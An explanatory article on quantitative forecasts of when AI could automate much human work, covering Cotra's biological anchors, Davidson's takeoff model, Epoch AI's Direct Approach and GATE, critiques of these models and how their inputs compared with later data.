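# Forecasting when AI could do a large share of human work: scaling models and their record

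## What the forecasts predict and what they are built from

AI timelines forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will be able to do work that people now do. Some collect opinions from surveys of researchers or from prediction markets. Others use models, in which a forecaster measures how fast the inputs to AI (computing power, better algorithms, data) are growing, or how fast its results are improving, and extends the trend until it reaches a level that ought to be enough for AI to do that work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy used the human brain to guess that level, and it served as a template for the models of the following years.

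### The events that forecasters date

Two models can disagree by decades because they forecast different events. The early target was *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. Modelling requires an event that is easier to measure. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the first year in which gross world product or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive. The population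 condition covers the case where AI devastates the world without ever speeding up economic growth.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts tasks instead. A cognitive task, in his sense, is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's work includes some. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and asks when AI could "readily" automate 20% of the total, and when 100%. Three conditions sit inside that phrase:

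- The engineering and reorganisation needed to use AI for the task would be profitable.
- Organisations could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority.
- Enough computer chips exist to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. Driverless vehicles and a few other successes might get AI to 5%, while at 50% the world might already look transformed. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of it pays for labour.

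AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when narrower events will happen, most of them inside AI companies. One is *Automated Coder* (AC). Under the wording the group adopted in August 2026, AC is the point at which the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than all use of AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines AC more exactly, as the point at which AIs running on 5% of the company's computing power get as much coding done as the whole human staff would without AI. A company past that point may well keep its engineers, because people and AI together can still get more done than AI alone.

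Besides coding, research requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) meets the standard for an Automated Coder (AC) and, using 1% of the company's computing power, supplies as much research taste as a staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. In the model, this means a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given three months' preparation and the resources of a large technology company. AI Futures Project calls its step from research ability to general ability very rough, so its TED-AI dates are less certain than its AC dates.

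### From "could do it" to "does it"

These events can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A claims handler at a car insurer settles routine claims, and each one costs the insurer $10 to handle.

In year 0 an AI system matches the claims handler's accuracy in a test, but each claim costs $15 in computing and checking. AI could do the task, but at that price the insurer has no reason to use it. By year 2 the cost has dropped to $4, which makes AI cheaper than the handler. But the system still can't write to the insurer's old policy database, the regulator wants a named person responsible for every refusal, and managers are busy with a merger. AI doesn't settle most of the routine claims until year 7, when the handler spends her day on the disputed ones.

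A capability test would date this task to year 0. Davidson's definition would date it to year 2 if chips were plentiful and the insurer could have made the changes within a year, even though it had other priorities. Employment statistics would show little before year 7.

Real delays have been longer than that. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a claims department. Davidson generally expects AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, but thinks systems well above human ability might eliminate the delays.

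Even forecasts of capability alone depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. AI Futures Project quotes the survey's phrase for the later milestone as "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", which is about what machines could do, although Sarma and colleagues describe the milestone as requiring economic deployment too. Much of the gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

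### Compute, algorithms and data

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Forecasters call the total amount of calculation this takes the model's *training compute*, and they measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Because the totals are enormous, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is an increase of two orders of magnitude.

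*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. *Effective compute* is the FLOP actually used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^27 in 2020 terms.

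This is convenient because one number now stands for hardware, money and ideas together. But "the same performance" has to be measured on a particular task, and a trick that saves 90% of the compute on one test may save nothing on another. Epoch AI warns that progress measured on a single narrow task probably overstates progress in general. AI Futures Project concedes that effective compute is undefined until someone picks a measure of capability, and that the idea of one quantity of compute determining capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now displays by default the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In the underlying model, each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds the same number of points to that score.

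These models treat data worse than any other input. Davidson leaves it out and lists this as a limitation of his framework. AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Epoch AI's 2023 essay defends putting compute first. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and the most efficient recipe increases both at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much text. That argument concerns the total amount of text, but Epoch AI thought automation was more likely to stall on particular essential tasks with little good training data. For example, the internet has far more prose about insurance than records of how claims handlers settled difficult cases.

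### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a pattern that researchers find by training models of different sizes and comparing their errors, measured as *loss*. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, so confident correct guesses give a low loss.

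As compute grows, with model size and data in balance, loss falls along a power law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to measured runs. If b were 0.05 (an invented value), ten times the compute would multiply the part of the loss above E by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each further factor of ten would remove another 11% of what was left. Because each such reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before, forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude.

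The scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, called the loss, but not whether the model can settle a claim or run a laboratory. A forecaster must therefore add a second step, from loss to useful ability, which has much less evidence behind it. Some of that evidence is encouraging. Epoch AI cites Owen (2023), who found that average scores on broad collections of test questions rise smoothly and can be predicted fairly well from the loss. However, Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, though Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps are illusory.

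Epoch AI suggests that simple arithmetic can produce such a jump. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of jobs (0.95^50). At 99% per step, it finishes about 60%. A modest gain on single steps has made a useless system fairly useful. A forecaster could have predicted this by measuring single-step accuracy and extrapolating, but Epoch AI found no measurements to extrapolate from for most tasks in the economy.

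### The division at the bottom of the models

Take away the refinements and the models share one piece of arithmetic:

years to go = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The denominator is a sum because effective compute in the largest training run is the product of money spent, FLOP per dollar and the quality of the algorithms, and when quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add.

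As an invented example, suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 effective FLOP, and AI able to do most office work needs 10^33, which is six orders of magnitude more. Each year, spending doubles (0.3 orders of magnitude), chips give 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar (0.15), and algorithms double in efficiency (0.3). Effective compute then grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 years. Doubling that rate to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year halves the wait to 4 years, but it requires effective compute to grow about 32-fold each year instead of 5.6-fold.

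The requirement matters just as much and is usually harder to know. The table shows how many years remain under three guesses at the distance to the requirement and three at the speed of progress.

| Orders of magnitude missing | 0.5 gained per year | 0.75 gained per year | 1.5 gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 6 | 12 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 9 | 18 years | 12 years | 6 years |

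Davidson starts from this calculation. He guesses that four orders of magnitude separate AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could do them all. He assumes an average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 8 years. He considers any distance from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which would take 2 to 16 years at the same speed.

Forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete, make the same calculation with doublings. They multiply the number of doublings still needed by the time each one takes. The more elaborate models differ mainly in allowing the pace of progress to change. Shortages of chips, energy, investment or staff would slow it, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up.

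### How to read a forecast date

Modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation rather than rely on one guess for each input. A computer draws every uncertain number at random from a plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a spread of dates. The *median* is the date with half the probability before it and half after, and the *mode* is the most likely year.

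A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be far apart, because transformative AI can't arrive earlier than now but can always take longer. In Epoch AI's 2023 essay, the most likely year was 2029 and the median was 2045. The essay gave an 18% chance of arrival before 2030 and left 22% for 2100 or later. A headline saying that Epoch AI predicted either 2029 or 2045 would have been defensible, but it would have hidden how uncertain the author was.

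Modellers sometimes set every input to its middle value and report the result of that single run, which is often mistaken for the median. In the table above, the middle inputs give 8 years, but the median of the nine cells is 6 years if all are equally likely.

Newspapers have misreported changes in these forecasts by comparing different kinds of figures. The scenario *AI 2027* kept its title year because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered 2027 the most likely year, although his median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained this at publication in April 2025. When the group released a new model that December, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with the new model's result using a colleague's middle inputs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since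 AI 2027* (2026) objected that these figures were not comparable. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the newspapers measured the change from the wrong starting point.

A date can be a model's output or its author's own forecast, and the two can differ. AI Futures Project publishes both. Its authors adjust the model's output to allow for things the model leaves out and for mistakes they haven't found yet.

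Many forecasts are conditional. Epoch AI's essay predicted that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if no major regulation, war or other disaster intervened. Its median was about 20 years after allowing for delays and for errors in its own model. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. A government that halted large training runs would delay the real date without proving such a forecast wrong. Before August, the group's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between its older and newer dates may therefore come from this change in what it forecasts.

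## Forecasts from the computing power a human-level system would need

A forecaster has to estimate how much compute would be enough before dividing the missing orders of magnitude by the yearly gain. The human brain is the only system known to be capable of human-level thought, so people have used it as a benchmark for computers for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain and estimated about 10^13 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to match that by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected human-level machines in 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, relied on similar hardware trends around 2010 when he gave 2028 as his average estimate.

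The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP per second in 2008, a hundred times the speed he had thought a human-level system would need, but nobody could make it perform at that level. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec had already moved his forecast for human-level machines back thirty years, to around 2040. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power about tenfold, but because computers were doubling in speed every 18 months or so, that explains only about five years of the delay. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the original forecast failed because Moravec counted the computation a brain uses from moment to moment and left out the far larger amount that goes into learning.

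### The biological anchors report

In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so she combined several guesses, each based on something in biology. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, count six of these guesses, or "compute anchors".

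Three of them share a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

To estimate the computing power needed to run a human-level model, Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and allowed the model ten times as much. A network using that much computation would have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters. Existing neural networks need more training examples as they grow, and extending that pattern gave about 10^13 data points.

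The middle term, which Cotra called the *effective horizon length*, is the hardest to estimate. It is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months to tell whether a model learning to manage an insurance office made a good decision. Developers can average out noisy feedback by running many copies side by side, but this doesn't shorten the wait. Cotra didn't know which length applied to transformative work, so she used a short range (one second to about 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

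The table multiplies out middle values. Around each of them Cotra put a spread of several orders of magnitude.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Rough FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^16 × 30 seconds × 10^13 data points | 3 × 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^16 × 30,000 seconds × 10^13 data points | 3 × 10^33 | 30% |
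| Neural network, long horizon | 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 10^13 data points | 3 × 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback once a generation | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animal nervous systems since they first appeared | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

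The lifetime anchor looked too low from the start. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the anchor, taken literally, implied that a human-level system would need only about ten times as much. Cotra set her estimate for this anchor well above that figure and still gave it little weight.

The evolution anchor attracted the most ridicule, because nearly all the animals it counts are nematodes, which are tiny worms. They are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal with a brain. Alexander later gave the total as 10^45 FLOP, but about 10^25 FLOP per second over 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses a more technical complaint, that Cotra counted only the animals' neurons and left out the computing needed to simulate the world they lived in. One commenter replied that the worms hardly matter,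 and that the same amount of computing would give every human-sized creature about a graphics card's worth, enough for near-photorealistic surroundings. If that is right, adding the world might double the anchor, which is negligible for an estimate measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra then forecast what developers could afford:

- Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, until it hit about 1% of the largest economy's output.
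- The price of computing would halve every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, or cut it by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

For each future year, her model calculates what share of the mixture of anchors lies below the compute affordable that year. Alexander's 2022 walk-through on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

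Strictly speaking, those are the chances that enough compute would be affordable. Cotra thought they were too high for the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could delay developers even if they had the money, and too low for the 2070s, by which time someone would probably have found another way to build a human-level system. She also cautioned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had worked mostly on the model's structure and that its inputs were "very much in flux".

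### Working from text instead of brains

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates the required compute from scaling laws, without using biology. A model that could write scientific papers no reader could tell from a human researcher's could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into them. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore ask how much compute a model needs for its writing to stay indistinguishable from a person's over a whole paper.

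The part of the loss above its floor E, which is a × C^(−b) in the scaling law, measures how far the model's predictions differ from the way people really write. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the model and a human would each be to produce every token. Each token gives this judge, on average, a × C^(−b) units of evidence about who is writing, counted as natural logarithms of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 need 4.6 units, so:

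tokens before the judge is sure ≈ 4.6 ÷ (a × C^(−b))

If a model's loss is 0.1 above the floor (an invented figure), the judge detects it after about 46 tokens, or a couple of sentences. To go undetected for a 10,000-token paper, the model's loss must be within 0.00046 of the floor, which is 217 times closer. If b is 0.15, that requires 15.6 more orders of magnitude of compute.

No real reader is as perceptive as the ideal judge. If human judges need ten times as much text, the model only has to get about 22 times closer, and the computing requirement falls from 15.6 orders of magnitude to 8.9. This one guess about how perceptive readers are lowers the requirement by a factor of nearly five million. The exponent b matters about as much. With b at 0.12 and the ideal judge, the requirement rises from 15.6 orders of magnitude to 19.5.

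Another difficulty is that researchers estimate the floor, E, by extending a fitted curve, and an error of 0.01 in E would be about twenty times the gap this calculation depends on. Barnett and Besiroglu treat their result as an upper bound because AI could do valuable research without imitating human writing. But it may not be an upper bound, because a finished paper leaves out most of what happened in the laboratory. The method has one clear advantage over Cotra's. Its main quantities come from experiments on AI models, so better experiments can narrow the estimates.

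### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the biological anchors in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain and an AI system use computation differently, so the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. Even if Moravec's arithmetic had been perfect, in Yudkowsky's view, his date would have been wrong, because he had no reason to think that people in 2010 could turn that much computing power into a mind. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with a more fashionable method. He argued that if AI arrived around 2040, it would be built in a way that nobody in 2021 knew how to carry out. He also noted that her median was 30 years away, an interval AI forecasters often choose.

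Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the report gives something closer to a soft upper limit. Cotra had estimated the computing power needed for one brute-force route, he argued, so if someone finds a route that needs less, AI will come sooner and the estimate will still have been informative. He also didn't see the comparison with Moravec as an insult, because he thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive next to the views of the many people who assumed that nothing would happen for centuries.

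Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. An estimate of the computing power that one route needs gives an upper limit only if that route would produce a human-level system, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought something not too different from GPT was a strong contender for reaching human level.

Karnofsky has been closer to right on that narrower question so far. The scaling laws have mostly held, as Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, and no replacement for deep learning has turned up. But if the report's 2052 date is read as a soft upper limit, hardly anything could count against it, because any earlier date is compatible with that limit. Cotra herself recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate, which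 can turn out to be wrong.

One change of method since 2020 might count in Yudkowsky's favour. Developers now let models generate long chains of reasoning before answering, a technique called *test-time compute*. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to the retrospective, treats this as exactly the sort of shift he had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, while GPT-5 seems to have used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. That GPT-5 estimate is weakly sourced, since the essay takes it from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's figures. A commenter answered that the technique produced perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost, but that running it soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace orders-of-magnitude increases in training compute.

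Much of this disagreement is about how to classify test-time compute. Anyone who counts it as one more algorithmic improvement will say that Cotra's framework still holds. But almost any invention can be counted as algorithmic progress after the fact, and Cotra's estimate of that progress came from a period without test-time compute.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky also objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy answers, but he argues that a method that proposes nematodes as a guide to AI should make readers suspicious of its other proposals. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the headline date. That doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the remaining anchor is still based on the brain.

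The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two of its inputs. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, any requirement can be met, even the computing needed to rerun evolution. Alexander finds this unpersuasive, because the model is still needed to estimate when that will happen. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers, and that she admitted spending less time on it than on any other main component.

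### How the inputs turned out

That aside proved to be the most useful criticism anyone made. The paper, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), measured how much compute six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra deliberately assumed a slower rate, which moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She reasoned, sensibly, that researchers had been optimising directly for that benchmark, whereas nobody can do the same for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

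Alexander's retrospective relies on a report card that John Crox drew up in 2025 for Davidson's later model, using Epoch AI's measurements. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but algorithmic progress ran at about 3x a year rather than the 1.3x they had assumed. Alexander thinks AlexNet misled Cotra because matching an old image classifier is an easy target with few efficiency gains left to find, while many remained at the frontier of AI.

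Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6x a year adds 0.556 orders of magnitude annually, so crossing the gap takes 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years. Growth of 10.7x a year adds 1.029 orders annually, so the crossing takes 11.7 years. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would reduce 21.6 years to about 13, so on these figures that estimate accounts for most of the error. Using the 16-month halving time without Cotra's adjustment would have given about 18 years.

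In the same article, Alexander also gives 3.6x as Epoch AI's figure for growth in real compute, before any allowance for algorithms (3.6 × 3.0 is about 10.7). The two figures may match by chance, or one may be a mistake. Crox's own write-up instead compares about 2.5x a year in Davidson's original settings with about 12x in Epoch AI's data. The table shows how long the same gap takes to close at each rate.

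| Growth in effective compute per year | Basis | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | What Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 4.7x | Epoch AI's real compute with Cotra's algorithmic progress | 17.9 | 2037 |
| 10.7x | Epoch AI's data, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 2031 |
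| 12x | Epoch AI's data, according to Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |

Steady growth of 3.6x a year gives a date a decade earlier than Cotra's median. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 combine to give growth of about 2.4x a year, so 3.6x can at best describe the faster early years. Her forecast was therefore further from the measured pace than the headline comparison suggests.

Crox's figures also weaken the claim that algorithms explain nearly all of the error. In Davidson's settings, physical compute grew about 1.9x a year, while Epoch AI measured 4x to 5x. That error is about as large as the one in algorithmic progress. Cotra did better on compute. Alexander says she predicted the size of the largest 2025 training run almost exactly, when very few people expected companies to spend that much.

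She had discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools to change them. But Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had fixed the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress at single values while treating the computing requirement as wildly uncertain. Using a range for those rates too would have widened the spread of dates and made an early one more likely. The model instead gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as soon as the typical forecaster of early 2026 expected.

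A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure to give a respectable-sounding date, rather than the inputs, might have determined the result, so that a higher figure for algorithms would have led to a lower one elsewhere. Alexander replied that Cotra had used virtually the only suitable study available, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter then pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median earlier, to about 2040, through about five changes, none of them a plain increase in algorithmic progress. The update shows that a reasonable person had room to get an earlier date from the same model in 2020, but it doesn't explain why Cotra didn't.

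### The requirement is still untested

Alexander says that a 2020 model with corrected growth rates gives a date near 2030, as many forecasters now do, and he finds this somewhat reassuring. It is weaker support than it seems, because the 2030 date comes from Crox's re-run of Davidson's model, in which faster growth alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the computing requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on Crox's judgement of how much research AI could already automate. Some present-day forecasters also use the same framework with their own guess at the requirement, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

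Six years of data have tested the denominator of the division, the growth rate. Compute kept growing, regularly enough to measure, and more of it kept producing better AI. The numerator, the number of orders of magnitude still missing, has had no such test. Moving from the short horizon to the medium one adds three orders of magnitude, a quarter of the twelve-order gap, so the choice of horizon matters more than Alexander claims when he argues that it makes little difference against a gap that large. Those three orders add 2.9 years at growth of 10.7x a year, and would have added nearly eight at 2.4x. Fast growth has therefore reduced how far a mistake about the anchors shifts the forecast, but it hasn't made the anchors more accurate.

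Alexander also thinks recent AI rules out the short horizon, since models can already handle tasks that take people seconds and are working through those that take hours. But he is confusing Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training, with the length of the tasks a trained model can finish. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token now complete work that takes people hours, which if anything suggests that short feedback is less limiting than Cotra feared.

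Until transformative AI exists, an anchor can be shown to be wrong but can't be confirmed. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the raw lifetime figure, and GPT-4 didn't transform the world, so the lifetime anchor is wrong if taken literally. Two more anchors will soon face the same test. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year from GPT-3's level, it will pass the short-horizon value of 3 × 10^30 in 2027 and the medium-horizon value of 3 × 10^33 in 2030. If those years pass without transformative AI, defenders of the anchors can still say that the assumed 3x a year from better algorithms was too high, so effective compute hasn't really reached those levels.

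## Growth models in which AI speeds up its own development

The biological anchors report assumed that algorithms would improve at a fixed rate, however capable AI became. But an AI system that can do part of a researcher's job should speed up research, and the resulting better algorithms should let AI do more of the job. Since 2023, several forecasters have built models that include this feedback loop. These models still divide the progress needed by the rate of progress, but the rate now depends on how much progress AI has already made.

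The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research labour automation adds and how much harder the remaining problems become after each discovery.

### More labour, harder ideas

Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and 100 people work on it, one per task. AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does them almost instantly. The people move to the 50 tasks that remain, two to each, and the project runs twice as fast. If f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, then:

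speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was interested in programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. It gives a speed-up of 2 when f is 0.5, 10 when f is 0.9 and 100 when f is 0.99. Automating the first 90% of tasks makes the project ten times faster, and automating the next nine percentage points makes it ten times faster again. While people still do the last 1%, the project can't go more than 100 times faster, however good the AI is.

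The opposing effect comes from growth economics. *GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, writes it as:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP per real FLOP. I is yearly spending on research, and θ is a constant that fits the formula to today's growth rate. The exponent λ is below 1 because doubling spending produces less than twice as many ideas. The exponent φ is above 0 because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

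With GATE's preferred values, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling spending raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10%, while each doubling of efficiency lowers that rate by 20%. Spending must therefore rise almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles to keep software improving at a constant pace.

Acceleration looks more likely if the input is researchers instead of money. For labour, GATE sets λ at 0.4, so the research workforce must grow by a factor of 1.74 for each doubling of software efficiency. If AI did all the research, each doubling would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. That is more than the required 1.74, so each doubling would come sooner than the last, even without new chips.

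That conclusion holds whenever λ is larger than φ, and here it is only slightly larger. The figure of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. The argument also assumes that the extra AI researchers don't need extra chips for their experiments.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy simulates both effects in the Full Takeoff Model. The model's inputs are the compute needed to automate everything, the growth of human investment, and the rates at which software and chip research get harder. As effective compute in the largest training run rises, AI automates more tasks. This speeds up software and chip research and grows the wider economy, which can then fund a larger training run.

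Davidson estimated that AI would need 10,000 times more effective compute to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Using simple division, he first calculated that this would take 8 years. The table shows how his answer changed as he added detail.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Human investment modelled in more detail, with no help from AI | about 12 |
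| The same, with AI automating research and other work | about 5 |
| Median of many runs with random inputs | about 3 |

In Davidson's model the loop therefore removes about seven of the twelve years. The random runs are faster still, because some assume that human-level AI needs fairly little compute, which rules out a gap of 10,000, and others assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The runs vary widely, with one in ten taking less than 0.8 years and one in ten taking more than 12.5.

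Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors method gives with the same range of guesses for the compute required. The date is earlier because Davidson assumes larger budgets, includes AI's help with its own development, and allows that developers with huge numbers of chips might automate work sooner by running AI for longer.

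The factor of 10,000 is the weakest part because it rests on loose evidence about how the abilities of animals and AI models change with size.

John Crox's 2025 re-run kept Davidson's structure and changed two inputs. He replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, as the previous section described, and he estimated the training compute needed for full automation from the AI systems of late 2024 instead of from the brain. He put those systems' training at about 10^27 effective FLOP and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had allowed six orders of magnitude between AI that automates 1% of tasks and AI that automates all of them. Measured from the 2024 systems, that gap puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10^36.

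| | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's requirement | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Crox's requirement | 2032 | late 2028 |

The 2040 in the table comes from a single run with Davidson's preferred inputs, which is why it differs from his median of 2043. Crox's own headline estimate was about 2030, because he then allowed for training runs becoming too expensive to keep growing at the same pace, and averaged over a range of scenarios. Those scenarios had AI able to automate the whole economy at dates from 2026, which hasn't happened, to 2035.

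Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. He relied on tests in which AI matched people given between half an hour and four hours for a research engineering task. But the forecast isn't very sensitive to this guess. If 2024 systems could automate only 1%, the requirement rises to about 5 × 10^32, which delays the date by less than five months at growth of 12x a year. The re-run no longer uses the brain in its calculation, but it still uses Davidson's gap between 1% and 100% automation. If that gap is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, the date is almost two years later.

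### An economy that pays for its own automation

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI developed GATE. Like Davidson's model, it includes a growing economy, but it also calculates how much it would be worth investing in AI at each moment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output every year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, and the higher output pays for more investment.

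The link from compute to automation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (orders of magnitude gained ÷ Δ)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI has already automated, and Δ is Davidson's gap between the first serious automation and full automation. If, for illustration, f₀ is 5% and Δ is 4 orders of magnitude, AI that is two orders of magnitude into the gap is halfway across it and can do 5% + 95% × 0.5, or 52.5%, of tasks.

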